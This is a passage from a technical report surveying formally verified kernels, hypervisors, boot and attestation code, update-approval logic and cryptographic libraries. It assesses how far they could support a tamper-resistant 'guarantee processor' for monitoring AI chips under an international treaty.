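| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes, by August 2026 | Yes | No |
| Machine code matches the C code | Yes | No | Sources differ | No |
| Correct set-up of the programs on top | Yes | No | No | No |
| C code of the version with time budgets | In progress | In progress | Yes, by July 2026 | No |
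| Boot code and address translation for devices | No | No | No | No |

Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes the machine-code proof for RISC-V as finished, but the foundation's list shows one only for the 32-bit Arm chip. This disagreement matters because RISC-V is an open instruction set with open-source processor designs, which would suit states that want to inspect the hardware as well as the software. A designer would need to establish which configuration the machine-code proof covers.

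Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification work, closed two gaps in the proofs in 2026. It completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. This proof had to cover virtual processors, which the earlier security proofs did not include. Proofcraft also proved the C code of the mixed-criticality version on RISC-V. This version gives each thread a budget of processor time, so that a less important program cannot starve a critical one. That would be useful in a device that must check licences on time, although the announced proof covers functional correctness and not the security theorems. The work also uncovered some of the bugs fixed in version 16.0.0.

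Heiser (2026) states that seL4's verification applies only to a single core, and that work is under way on a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. He also reports a new analysis of the kernel's worst-case running time on open-source RISC-V cores. The earlier analysis had gone out of date because Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. A worst-case time is useful for a device that must react before a deadline, but it does not close timing channels, because a program can leak information through its timing while staying within the limit.

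### A proved component in a commercial cloud

seL4's developers designed a whole kernel for proof. Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead took the part of its hypervisor that keeps customers apart and made it a separate, smaller program. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced the result in December 2025. It became generally available in 2026 on all AWS servers that use the company's Graviton5 processor.

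The engine sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the tables that translate each virtual machine's addresses into locations in physical memory. A virtual machine cannot address a page that is not in its table. The larger hypervisor still decides when to start a machine or give it more memory, but it must request the change from the engine. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine is the only component that mediates access to customer data. A guarantee processor could be split the same way, with a large, changeable program making requests and a small, formally verified one deciding whether to carry them out.

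Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had already applied this idea to KVM in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*. They split KVM into a small core and a set of untrusted services, then proved security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying only the core. This offers a way around KVM's usual dependence on the surrounding Linux kernel.

AWS wrote its engine in a restricted subset of Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors, and represented that subset inside Isabelle/HOL. The team specified each operation by what must be true before it runs and what must be true afterwards. They used separation logic, a method for reasoning about one piece of memory without mentioning the rest, which suits a program whose main task is keeping pieces of memory apart.

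The team proved that the covered operations match their specifications, always finish and cause no memory or runtime errors. They also proved integrity, meaning that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other machine unchanged. The confidentiality theorem, much like seL4's, compares runs that differ in a machine's private data, but it allows certain planned releases of information. Reviewers have to read the list of permitted releases carefully. A treaty device would need a similar list, because its purpose is to release a verdict about data that otherwise stays secret.

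The developers separately verified the locks that coordinate several cores, using two other tools, Iris and Verus. Their proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Trusting the compiler may be acceptable for a company that controls its own build process, but two rival states would need another solution, such as the machine-code check that seL4 has on some processors.

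The proofs cover less than the first announcement implied. Mulligan described proofs for "all operations", with about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. The later figure is about 330,000 lines. In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues said the proofs covered the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, utility calls, and part of the code that handles failed memory accesses and similar events. They planned to extend the proofs to the virtual interrupt controller and the management of PCI devices, such as network cards. Saidi likewise limits the current claim to starting, running and removing virtual machines. The engine is in production use but contains both proved and unproved code.

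Neither Mulligan nor Saidi gives the number of lines of Rust, so it is hard to compare the engine's size with seL4's. The length of the proof is a poor substitute because, as AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* explains, much of the proof text describes the processor, the Rust code, the code's correct behaviour and the security properties. Reviewers would have to read some of those descriptions, since an error in the processor model could make every isolation theorem irrelevant to the real chip.

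Outsiders can inspect only part of the work so far. AWS has released AutoCorrode, its library for reasoning about Rust in Isabelle. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), a tutorial at the programming-languages conference PLDI, included exercises based on examples from the engine. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) also lists a public white paper on the design. Saidi wrote that AWS plans to make the source code and full proofs available to third parties for independent review, which falls short of publishing them. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System in 2023, before the engine existed.

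This is a pity, because checking the proof takes little time or hardware. AWS reports that Isabelle checked the quarter-million-line version in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. If treaty firmware came with its source and proofs, every party could repeat the check whenever the firmware changed.

### Arm's confidential-computing firmware and TickTock

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture makes a similar split, with a small piece of firmware protecting virtual machines from the hypervisor that manages them. Researchers at Columbia University and Arm verified an early version of the firmware in the proof assistant Coq and described the work in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (2022). Unlike seL4's proof, theirs covers C and assembly code calling each other, several cores running the firmware at once, and the unexpected order in which modern Arm cores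 can see each other's memory writes.

These gaps can therefore be closed, at least for a small program. But Arm's firmware kept changing, and a proof of an early version does not automatically apply to later ones. In 2023, Arm's engineers described a mixed approach, with a proof assistant for the specification, and a model checker and tests for the code. The model checker and tests are easier to rerun after each change, but they usually establish less than a full proof of correctness.

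TickTock, a research project published in 2025, concerns chips closer to the kind that a guarantee processor might start from. seL4 needs a processor with a memory management unit, the hardware that provides virtual memory. The OpenTitan security chip instead has a simpler unit that marks a few regions of memory as accessible or forbidden. Tock is an operating system for chips of this kind, with a kernel written in Rust.

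The TickTock researchers tried to verify that Tock keeps its programs apart, and found several bugs that broke the isolation. Many of them would have let a malicious program take over the whole system. Rust had not prevented these bugs because they lay in how the kernel calculated and set the boundaries of protected memory, and memory-safe code can still configure the hardware to protect the wrong region.

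The researchers then redesigned the relevant parts of Tock and verified the new version with Flux, which lets programmers attach logical conditions to Rust types and checks them with an automatic solver. For instance, a type can require that a program's memory never extends past the start of the kernel's. This result is narrower than seL4's functional correctness, and it relies on the solver being correct. It may still be the more practical model for a small security chip, where a full proof would require either new hardware or a new kernel.

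### A guarantee processor on a proved kernel

Suppose the parties build the guarantee processor around a 64-bit RISC-V core running seL4, with the rule, the signer and the update logic as separate programs. The kernel proofs would give them good reason to believe that a faulty rule cannot change the update logic or read the signing key through the kernel's memory. The proofs would apply to the new chip only if it behaved as the hardware model assumes. The chip would also need new low-level code, which someone would have to verify or review.

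Devices would cause the most trouble. An ordinary processor core could not copy network traffic at the speeds Petrie and Aarne want, so the network hardware would have to access memory directly. The seL4 proofs assume that devices with direct memory access are absent or behave correctly, because a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. The seL4 Foundation therefore requires formal verification of the drivers that control them. The network driver, which could otherwise stay outside the trusted code, would therefore become part of it.

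Many chips have a unit that restricts which memory each device can reach. This unit could keep the driver out of the trusted code again, but none of seL4's verified configurations covers it. AWS has not finished verifying its handling of PCI devices either. Designers could avoid the problem by giving the network hardware its own memory and connecting it to the trusted processor through a narrow, fixed channel, much as OctopOS does with its mailboxes, but they would then have to verify that channel.

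Repeating the AI chip's calculations raises the same difficulty, because a single general-purpose core is unlikely to be fast enough. Designers would have to use several cores, which the seL4 proofs do not yet cover, or add a separate arithmetic unit, which would probably need direct access to memory. A device that only counts operations and signs reports could stay within the scope of the existing proofs much more easily.

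Timing matters more when the rules are unproved. A rule may need to read confidential information about the owner's models to judge compliance. A hostile rule can leak that information through the timing of the device's reports by finishing early to signal a 1 and late to signal a 0, even if every report contains only the agreed verdict. Sending reports on a fixed schedule would block this channel, but others that the confidentiality theorem does not cover could remain in the caches and other hardware that programs share.

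The kernel proofs also do not cover the trusted programs that run on the kernel. The parties would still need to verify the operation counter, the signer and the code that approves updates, as well as the boot code that loads the kernel.

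## Proofs of boot, update and attestation code

seL4's guarantees begin only once the kernel is running, so the parties must also trust the program that loads it. Boot code is usually the smallest program on a device. For example, riotboot, which starts an open-source operating system for small networked devices, has only about 150 lines of C.

Boot code is also the most exposed program, because it runs before the usual defences exist. Cook, Khazem and colleagues explain in *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers* (2020) that there is no operating system yet to randomise memory addresses or contain a mistake. Boot code is also difficult to test, because engineers can observe it only through debug ports, can hardly step through it, and may find that added logging makes it too large for its memory chip. An attacker who controls boot code can start any program or prevent the machine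 from starting.

Nobody can patch the first boot stage if it is in read-only memory, and on some devices the second stage is almost as hard to repair. Tao, Rastogi and colleagues describe in *DICE* a boot standard under which any change to the second stage also changes the device's cryptographic identity. The manufacturer must then issue new certificates, which may mean recalling the devices. This code is especially worth proving correct because it is short and seldom changes, and any mistakes in it may last for the life of the chip.

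### Loading the next program

riotboot looks through several slots in flash memory, each of which may hold a copy of the operating system. It tests each copy against a checksum, picks the valid copy with the highest version number, and jumps to it. Yuan and Talpin, in *Verified functional programming of an IoT operating system's bootloader*, rewrote this program in F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer states conditions next to the code, an automatic solver tries to prove them, and another tool translates the result into C. The final jump takes five machine instructions that C cannot express, so Yuan and Talpin also wrote a mathematical model of the Arm instruction set.

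They proved that if riotboot finds a suitable copy, that copy passes the checksum and no valid copy is newer. The processor also ends up in the right mode and at the right address, without any unsafe memory access. The work took about a month. The specification is about 180 lines, slightly longer than the code, but the solver automated almost all of the proof, so they wrote only 12 lines of it by hand.

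The main weakness for a treaty device is the checksum. It detects accidental damage but involves no secret, so anyone can compute it. An attacker who can write to flash memory could install a malicious program with a correct checksum and a very high version number. riotboot would select that program, and the proof would still hold. A treaty device would need to check a signature instead.

The processor model also needs careful reading. In the paper, the formal rule for the jump instruction selects the opposite processor mode from the one given in the explanation. This is presumably a misprint, because the final theorem would be false under the printed rule and F* would have rejected the proof. But F* could not have caught an error in the model if the theorem still held.

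Yuan and Talpin also removed a comparison from the original code after finding that both sides always had the same value. A treaty device might need such a comparison, because a voltage attack that skips one check may not skip the next. Designers of secure boot code often repeat checks for this reason, but the repetition appears redundant in a proof that assumes perfect hardware.

Amazon analysed its existing boot code without changing it. Cook and colleagues used CBMC, a model checker for C, on 783 lines that run when a server is switched on. CBMC unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and checks that no run could need more iterations. It then converts the program into a logical formula that has a solution only if some input causes a memory error. This method suits boot code because its loops mostly run over arrays of known length.

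The hardware was harder to represent because boot code reads devices through fixed memory addresses, and the values there depend on the device. Cook and colleagues let every read from a device return any value of the right type, so their theorem holds for every boot configuration, device configuration and program that the first stage might load. This would be useful in a treaty device, whose owner may tamper with its settings.

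They also had to extend CBMC to read the linker script, a build file that sets where code and data go in memory, because the same C code can be safe with one script and unsafe with another. Reviewers of treaty firmware would therefore have to audit the build files along with the source.

The proof covers only memory safety. It assumes that the cryptographic functions have no side effects and may return any value. It would therefore hold even if a signature check accepted every program, so it does not show that the server runs only approved code. The entry for *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers* in the UK's 2021 research assessment claims that the servers "cannot be forced to boot in an attacker-modified state", which is much stronger than what was proved. According to the same entry, the code runs on more than 300,000 servers.

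AWS reruns the analysis automatically whenever a developer changes the code, so a later change cannot reintroduce a memory error undetected. But the code is proprietary, so a foreign government could not repeat the analysis.

### Reporting which program has loaded

Secure boot on its own accepts any properly signed program, including an old version with a known flaw. Measured boot deals with this by recording a hash of each program before it runs, so that an inspector can later see exactly what the device loaded. The standard that Tao and colleagues verified is called DICE, for Device Identifier Composition Engine, and it is designed for chips too cheap to carry a separate security processor. When the device starts, the DICE code does the following:

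1. It copies the next program, called L0, into memory and checks its signature.
2. It combines a secret unique to the device with a hash of L0. The formula is CDI = HMAC(UDS, Hash(L0)), where UDS is the device's secret, HMAC is a keyed hash function, and CDI is the resulting value.
3. It switches off access to the UDS until the next reset and erases any copies.
4. It passes the CDI to L0 and jumps to the copy of L0 that it checked.

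L0 derives a signing key from the CDI, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. If an owner changes one bit of L0, its hash, the CDI and the signing key all change, so the altered program cannot use the approved program's key to impersonate it. L0 then creates a second key for the next program and signs a certificate containing that program's hash.

Tao and colleagues wrote a version of this code, called DICE*, in F*. They proved that it computes the right values, makes no memory errors and does not copy its secrets into its outputs. They also proved that its secrets do not affect which instructions it runs or which memory addresses it uses. This prevents the most common timing leaks. On a commercial microcontroller, the verified code had little or no effect on the firmware's size or start-up time.

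Much of the work went into certificates. If two different hashes could produce the same certificate, an owner could run a malicious program whose certificate appeared to describe an approved program. Tao and colleagues therefore proved that each certificate's contents have exactly one encoding.

The proof does not cover the chip-specific routines that read the secret, switch off access to it and clear temporary memory. The F* model of memory does not include data left behind when a function returns, so a person must confirm that the clearing routine runs last. This is easy because the main function consists of three calls. Reviewers must also trust F*, its solver, the translator to C and usually the C compiler.

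The specification also hashes the UDS before using it as the HMAC key, a step missing from the formula that Tao and colleagues give in the text. The extra hash should not weaken the scheme, but reviewers would find it only by comparing the specification with the standard. In a 2024 talk about DICE, Mihalcea asked whether current tools can produce verified code that remains readable and easy to maintain. Readability would matter a great deal if several governments had to review the code.

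DICE* also assumes that the manufacturer gives certificates only to genuine devices. A government that controlled the manufacturer could have it certify a key stored on an ordinary computer. That computer could then sign any report, and no proof about the firmware would reveal this.

Measured boot records which programs started, but an attacker may change a program later. *VRASED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) presents a verified method for checking a running device's memory. An inspector sends a new random number, and the device returns an HMAC computed from that number and the contents of its memory. Computing the HMAC requires a secret key that only the code performing the computation may read.

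VRASED protects the key with a small hardware module beside the processor. The module watches the processor's signals and resets the device if a program breaks a rule. The rule protecting the key can be written as:

G(the current instruction is outside the attestation code ∧ the processor is reading the key's memory → reset)

Here G means "at all times". Another rule prevents programs from jumping into the middle of the attestation code or interrupting it.

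The proof has three parts. A model checker confirms that the hardware module enforces each rule. The HMAC function comes from HACL*, a library with its own proofs. A theorem prover then shows that the rules and the software together give the intended security. This combination exposed a flaw in an earlier design called SMART. Interrupts can still occur for a short time after a program switches them off, but SMART assumed they stop immediately, so an attacker could use the delay to steal the key.

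The guarantee depends on seven assumptions about the processor and compiler, such as that the program counter always holds the address of the current instruction. It holds against an attacker who controls all other software and the hardware that copies memory directly, but not against one who opens the chip. The prototype's processor can address only about 64 kilobytes of memory, so the proof would not apply to a much larger guarantee processor without substantial new work.

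VRASED's shared key would be unsuitable for a treaty. The inspector holds the same key as the device, so the inspecting government could forge a report that incriminates its rival, and nobody else could tell which side had produced it. Public-key signatures avoid this because the inspector can check them without being able to create them.

*PARseL*, by De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, describes a design that supports such signatures and runs on seL4. The design improves on an earlier system in which one process handled attestation and networking and started every application, so the trusted code changed whenever an application did. PARseL moves networking and all application-specific work out of the trusted code. Besides the kernel, the only trusted code is a process that starts the others and a process that signs measurements. The team proved the attestation code correct and memory-safe.

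On a treaty device, this arrangement would let the parties replace a monitoring rule without changing the code that reports it. Each replacement would require a restart, because PARseL measures programs only when they load. The prototype ran on the i.MX 6, the chip with the most complete seL4 proofs. But PARseL relies on secure boot working, so it would still need a trustworthy bootloader.

A device with several processors has another weakness at start-up, because the processor that starts first usually trusts the others without checking their identity. *PA-Boot* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who intercepts a machine in transit and swaps one of its chips. In its protocol, the first processor checks the other's certificate, challenges it to prove that it holds the matching key, and sets up an encrypted channel. The protocol would be relevant to Petrie and Aarne's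 suggestion to use guarantee processors from three manufacturers.

PA-Boot verifies its protocol in Isabelle/HOL with 306 lemmas and theorems in about 7,100 lines. Its C code was checked against the verified model only by review, so a coding mistake could still break the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the first processor is genuine.

### Proving a result that passes through untrusted software

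An inspector needs to draw a conclusion from a report that has passed through software the owner controls. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) provides proof rules for systems that mix trusted, untrusted and attested code. Earlier formal work covered only one of these at a time.

Their introductory example has a client that wants the result of a calculation. The calculation runs in an enclave, a program with its own protected memory. An untrusted program starts the enclave and carries the answer back to the client. To keep the example simple, the correct answer is always 42. The proof has three steps:

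1. The enclave's code is known, so ordinary program verification shows that it never signs any answer except 42.
2. The untrusted program could contain anything. A general theorem, which the team calls a universal contract, limits what any program on the machine can do. Such a program cannot forge permission to access memory, and it cannot produce a message that passes as the enclave's unless the message satisfies the condition from the first step.
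3. The client checks the enclave's identity and the signature on the answer. If both checks succeed, the answer must be 42.

In a treaty device, the condition in the first step might be that the reported number of operations is never lower than the true number. The untrusted program would be the owner's operating system, which nobody would have to inspect. One of the three larger examples is a model of a trusted sensor that reports its readings in this way.

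The team checked all the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. The proofs cover a simplified machine, loosely based on the CHERI family of processors, in which hardware checks a permission token at every memory access. They cover attestation only between programs on the same machine. A treaty would need a proof that also covers a remote inspector and the device's real firmware. Cerisier is more useful as a method for that proof than as a component to reuse.

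### Nvidia's use of SPARK

At least one maker of AI chips already proves properties of some of its firmware. AdaCore (2019), which sells tools for SPARK, announced that Nvidia would rewrite selected security-critical firmware from C into the programming languages Ada and SPARK. SPARK is a restricted form of Ada in which programmers state what must be true before and after each routine, and automatic solvers try to prove that the code meets those conditions.

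Nvidia had begun with a trial in 2018. Daniel Rohrer, its vice-president for software security, told AdaCore that "testing security is pretty much impossible", because a company can never be sure that it has tested enough. Nvidia therefore preferred proof to testing wherever proof was possible.

AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era* describes two levels of proof. For its most critical components, Nvidia proves the absence of runtime errors, such as numeric overflow or access outside an array's bounds. For its root-of-trust applications, it also proves that the code conforms to a specification. SPARK users rate proof of the absence of runtime errors as silver, proof of selected important properties as gold, and proof of complete correctness as platinum. AdaCore's description does not make clear whether the root-of-trust code reaches gold or platinum.

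The silver level would help with the operation counter in a treaty device. If the programmer declares the counter as an ordinary integer, SPARK requires a proof that it never exceeds its maximum. But Ada also has number types that restart from zero by design, and with one of those the same overflow would count as correct behaviour. A silver-level proof also would not rule out a counter that missed half the operations without causing a run-time error.

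Nvidia has also used SPARK in DriveOS, its operating system for vehicles, to meet the highest assurance level of the car-safety standard ISO 26262. That standard mainly addresses dangerous malfunctions, whereas a treaty device must also withstand deliberate attacks by its owner.

AdaCore reports that Nvidia has published the development process it follows for DriveOS. Nvidia's *Maximum Security Vision* mentions only "certain firmware elements", and the firmware and its proofs appear to remain private. Most of the public account comes from AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, so its claims deserve some caution. The tools also have an open-source edition, so other governments could rerun the proofs if Nvidia released the annotated source code.

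### A proof of update approval

The `approve` function, which checks whether enough parties have signed a firmware update, is condensed from pseudocode by Petrie and Aarne. The treaty guarantee would be that a device accepts an image (a complete firmware file) only if at least k distinct authorised parties signed it.

The full version first hashes the image and checks each signature against the hash. It skips any name that is unauthorised or already counted.

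Suppose the list has m signatures. Let G(j) be the set of authorised names that have a valid signature on this image among the first j. For any k of at least 1, the property to prove is:

The function returns True exactly when |G(m)| ≥ k.

The vertical bars mean the number of members in the set. The statement that holds at the start of every pass through the loop, known as the loop invariant, takes this form after j signatures:

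`valid` = G(j) and |G(j)| < k

Both sets gain a name only when a valid signature appears under an authorised name that the function has not yet counted, so they stay equal. Once each set has k members, the function can return True without reading the rest of the list, because later signatures can only add names to G.

If the loop finishes without returning, j equals m. The invariant then gives |G(m)| < k, so returning False is correct. The loop always terminates because the list has a fixed length.

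Suppose there are five authorised parties, A to E, and an update needs three of them, so n = 5 and k = 3. The owner submits seven signatures:

| Signature | Action | Names counted so far |
|---|---|---|
| B, on this image | Counts B | B |
| F, who is not authorised | Skips it | B |
| B, a second time | Skips it | B |
| D, on an older image | Rejects it, because the hash does not match | B |
| A, on this image | Counts A | A, B |
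| D, on this image | Counts D and returns True | A, B, D |
| E, on this image | Does not examine it | A, B, D |

D's first signature shows why the specification should use "exactly when" and not just "only if". If the function recorded each name before checking its signature, it would skip D's valid signature because it had already recorded D's name. Anyone delivering the update could then block it by placing an invalid signature under every party's name at the front of the list. This faulty version still accepts an image only if enough parties signed it, so it satisfies the treaty guarantee as first stated. It fails the stricter specification because it can reject an image that enough parties signed.

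A model checker could also find this mistake. Each entry in the list is either an unauthorised name or one of five authorised names with a valid or invalid signature, so it has 11 possibilities. There are 1,948,717 lists of up to six entries, few enough for a computer to try them all.

The treaty guarantee follows from this result only if the keys and signatures are secure, nobody can find two images with the same hash, and each authorised name belongs to a different party.

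### What the approval function leaves to other code

The function does not check version numbers, so other code has to stop an owner from reinstalling an old image with a known flaw. Petrie and Aarne rely on a protection in which the device stores a version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware. The firmware's version number must be part of the signed image, or the owner could change it.

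If the device raises the stored number before trying the new image, a faulty update could leave it with no firmware it is allowed to run. If it waits until the new image has started successfully, the owner might keep the old version usable by cutting the power at the right moment each time. The code that raises the number needs its own specification, which must cover a loss of power at any point.

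The function does not check which type of device an image is meant for. The parties might sign one image for laboratory devices, with debugging switched on, and another for devices in working data centres. The function would then accept the laboratory image on a data centre device. To prevent this, the signed image could include a device type, which the boot code would compare with a value fixed in the chip.

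Two names that share a public key can also defeat the threshold. If the authorised list gives D and E the same key, whoever holds the private key can submit one signature under both names, and the function will count two approvals. Only one more party would then have to sign to reach the required three. If three names shared a key, its holder could approve an update alone. The proof would still hold in both cases, since each name has a valid signature.

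The function could prevent this by counting distinct keys instead of names. The device could also compare every pair of keys whenever the list changes, which takes only ten comparisons for five parties. Neither method would stop one government from registering two different keys under two names. The parties would have to prevent that when they drew up the list, for example by having each government present its key in person.

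The function also relies on its caller to supply the right list of parties and the right value of k. Petrie and Aarne suggest that small changes to settings could need fewer signatures than replacing the firmware completely. Another routine would then have to classify each update. If an owner could disguise new firmware as a change of settings, the function would apply the lower threshold and still meet its specification.

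The update installer must use the same bytes that the function checked. If the image stays in memory the owner can alter, the owner could replace it between the check and installation. DICE avoids this at start-up by running the copy it has just checked. An update routine would likewise need to install the copy it checked, with an isolation kernel or separate hardware protecting that copy.

An approved update can also change who approves the next one. With five parties and a threshold of three, any three could sign an update that removes the other two from the list of approvers. The function would work correctly before and after the update, but two governments would lose their say over the device. Requiring all five signatures to change the list would prevent this, but it would also let any one party veto a change. The rule would last only if ordinary updates could not alter the code that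 enforces it. Petrie and Aarne warn that if such a permanent restriction had a security flaw, the parties could not patch it without the cooperation of the devices' users.

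## Proofs of cryptographic libraries

The proof of `approve` assumes that its signature-checking function is correct. That function is much longer than `approve` and depends on code for hashing and arithmetic. A guarantee processor needs cryptographic code for almost everything it does. It hashes updates and logs, checks the parties' signatures, signs its own claims, agrees on keys with other devices, encrypts the links between chips and generates random numbers.

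The firmware's cryptography may also have to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the methods behind most of today's signatures and key exchanges. Its owner could then decrypt traffic recorded years earlier, or forge the parties' signatures and install new firmware. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published lattice-based replacements, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. If the first boot stage is in read-only memory, the parties would have to choose its signature method before knowing whether such a computer would ever exist.

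### Four claims a proof can make

A supplier who describes a library as "formally verified" may mean any of four things.

Memory safety, which Amazon proved for its boot code, means that the code reads and writes only the memory it should.

Functional correctness means that the code computes the result the standard defines, for every input the specification allows. For example, a correct signature check accepts exactly the signatures that are valid under the standard.

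Correct code can still leak a key through its running time. Timing proofs, like the one for DICE*, usually show secret independence, meaning that secrets affect neither the instructions nor the memory addresses used. They also have to rule out using secrets in instructions such as division, whose running time depends on the numbers involved. The company Cryspen found a secret-dependent division while verifying its own ML-KEM code (Cryspen, 2025). The same flaw, known as KyberSlash, was in other implementations already used in products. The owner of a treaty device could time it for months, so a leak like this might eventually reveal the signing key.

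The remaining claim is that the algorithm itself is secure. A security proof shows that anyone who could break the algorithm could also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is too hard to solve in practice. A proof assistant can check this proof, but not whether the problem is really that hard. Rival states have good reason to care about the algorithm's security, because a correct implementation of an algorithm with a backdoor includes the backdoor. In 2014 NIST withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random number generator, after leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had built a backdoor into it.

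### A modular reduction and a lost carry

ML-KEM does its arithmetic modulo 3,329, so only the remainder after dividing by 3,329 matters. Because division is slow and can leak secrets, fast code avoids it. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, give a short routine, simplified from Microsoft's library SymCrypt, that finds the remainder of any x below 6,658:

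q = ⌊1,290,168 · x / 2³²⌋

r = x − 3,329 · q

The brackets mean rounding down. The constant is 2³²/3,329 rounded up, so q is the whole number of times 3,329 goes into x. To divide by 2³² and round down, a processor only has to drop the last 32 binary digits. If x is 5,000, then q is 1 and r is 1,671, the correct remainder.

Functional correctness means that r is the correct remainder for every x below 6,658. After the proof assistant Lean has stepped through the code, it still has to prove that the second multiplication does not overflow, that the subtraction does not go below zero, and that r is the correct remainder. Lean proves all three automatically.

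The limit on x is cautious, since the routine works up to 2,173,835. At 2,173,836, the rounding in the constant makes q one too large and the subtraction gives −1. Only one in 3,329 of the next two million or so inputs fails, so a test of 1,000 random inputs from that range would miss the error about 74% of the time.

Such mistakes occur because fast implementations postpone reductions as long as possible. Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* explains that average values are much smaller than the worst case, so an overflow can pass every test and then appear in production. In *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026), Apple reports that its proofs exposed a missing step in an early ML-DSA implementation. Without it, a value could in rare cases leave its expected range and produce a wrong result that existing tests did not catch.

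Carry errors can be far rarer. Elliptic-curve code often adds 256-bit numbers, which a 64-bit processor stores as four words. An incoming carry passes through a word only if the two values being added there sum to exactly 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the code loses the carry in that case, random additions would trigger the mistake at any one word about once in 2⁶⁵ attempts, which would take more than 1,000 years at a billion additions a second. But an attacker who reads the code can construct a failing input. A correctness proof has to cover this case, so it cannot succeed until someone fixes the code.

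### HACL* and Fiat-Crypto: generating code from a proof

HACL* is a general-purpose library from researchers at Inria, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They write most of it in Low*, a subset of F* that is close to C, and prove each algorithm correct against a mathematical version of its standard. The KaRaMeL tool then discards the proofs and translates the program into C. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, who use HACL* in their VRASED design, list memory safety, functional correctness and secret independence among the library's proved properties.

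In 2021, *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* reported that the library had 105,000 lines of F* for 72,000 lines of C. By 2026 it had grown to 245,000 lines of F* and 135,000 lines of generated code, according to *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). It also has 1,800 lines of unverified, hand-written C that handle differences between platforms and have caused most of the reported bugs. Firefox, Linux and Python all include code from HACL*.

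EverCrypt is an interface on top of HACL* that chooses at run time between portable C and faster verified assembly, depending on the processor's features. Ho and colleagues note that adopters commonly kept their own unverified code to make this choice. A treaty device has one known processor, so it could omit this layer.

Fiat-Crypto covers much less, generating code for arithmetic modulo a prime, the innermost part of elliptic-curve cryptography. Its developers proved their method in the proof assistant Rocq for a general prime and word size, so they can produce code for a new curve or processor without a new proof. Slides from the OpenSSL Conference list C, Rust and Go among its output languages, and Google's BoringSSL library uses it.

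The parts of a signature algorithm beyond its arithmetic need their own proof, which must be compatible with the proof of the arithmetic. AWS based its elliptic-curve proofs on Fiat-Crypto's specification, but some builds take their arithmetic from a different library with a separate specification. AWS warns that the overall result for those builds is conditional. Treaty reviewers would need to check compatibility wherever proofs are combined, even if each proof were sound.

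### s2n-bignum and Jasmin: proofs that reach machine code

AWS's *s2n-bignum* is a library of assembly routines for large-number arithmetic. Its proofs, written in the proof assistant HOL Light, cover the exact bytes that the processor runs, so reviewers do not have to trust a compiler or an assembler. Each theorem states that if those bytes are in memory and the inputs meet certain conditions, the processor will eventually finish with the correct result, having changed only the registers and memory that the theorem lists.

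The s2n-bignum proofs still depend on a hand-written model of the processor's instructions. AWS compares this model with real processors by testing random instructions on both, in 30-minute runs on eight processor cores. HOL Light's core is only about 400 lines of code, and the s2n-bignum developers know of no error in it since 2003 that would allow a false theorem. HOL Light can also export its proofs, so a government could check them with separate programs instead of relying on HOL Light.

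Since late 2025 the project has also proved memory safety and secret independence, and these proofs now cover nearly all the functions that AWS uses in its main cryptographic library, AWS-LC. The extra work can be modest. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025), adding secret independence lengthened one routine's proof from 2,303 to 2,633 lines.

If another project reassembles the source code, the proofs may not apply to the result, because a different assembler can produce different bytes. The mlkem-native project, which uses the same proof tools, has seen assemblers swap an instruction's operands to save space. No automatic check compares the new bytes with the proved ones. A treaty could catch any differences by having every party compare the firmware image with the bytes in the proofs.

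Jasmin is a programming language that combines loops and procedures with direct control over machine instructions. Its compiler has a correctness proof in Rocq. Developers prove Jasmin programs correct in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. *The Last Mile* (2019) explains that compilation preserves both correctness and protection against timing attacks.

EasyCrypt can also check security proofs, so this approach can cover all four claims. *Formosa-Crypto's Formally Verified ML-KEM implementations* contains proofs that the algorithm is secure and that the code is correct and safe. Secure here means that an attacker cannot distinguish the agreed key from a random one, even if the device processes other messages the attacker chooses. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) extends this work to the compiler, showing that the machine code keeps the security of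 the source. The main limitation for a treaty device is that the code runs only on Intel and AMD processors with particular vector instructions.

### Verified ML-KEM and ML-DSA in 2026

Several large companies now ship post-quantum code with proofs, but the coverage varies.

| Implementation | Code with a correctness proof | Timing proof | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlkem-native and mldsa-native | Assembly routines for 64-bit Arm and x86 | The same assembly, where it handles secrets | AWS-LC, rustls, liboqs |
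| Microsoft SymCrypt | ML-KEM and an experimental ML-DSA, in Rust | None | Windows test builds (ML-KEM) |
| Apple corecrypto | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in C and Arm assembly | None | Apple's operating systems |
| libcrux | Many core modules of both algorithms | Checks on source code only | Firefox, Signal, OpenSSH |
| Formosa | ML-KEM for x86 | The Jasmin tools support it | Signal, PQShield |

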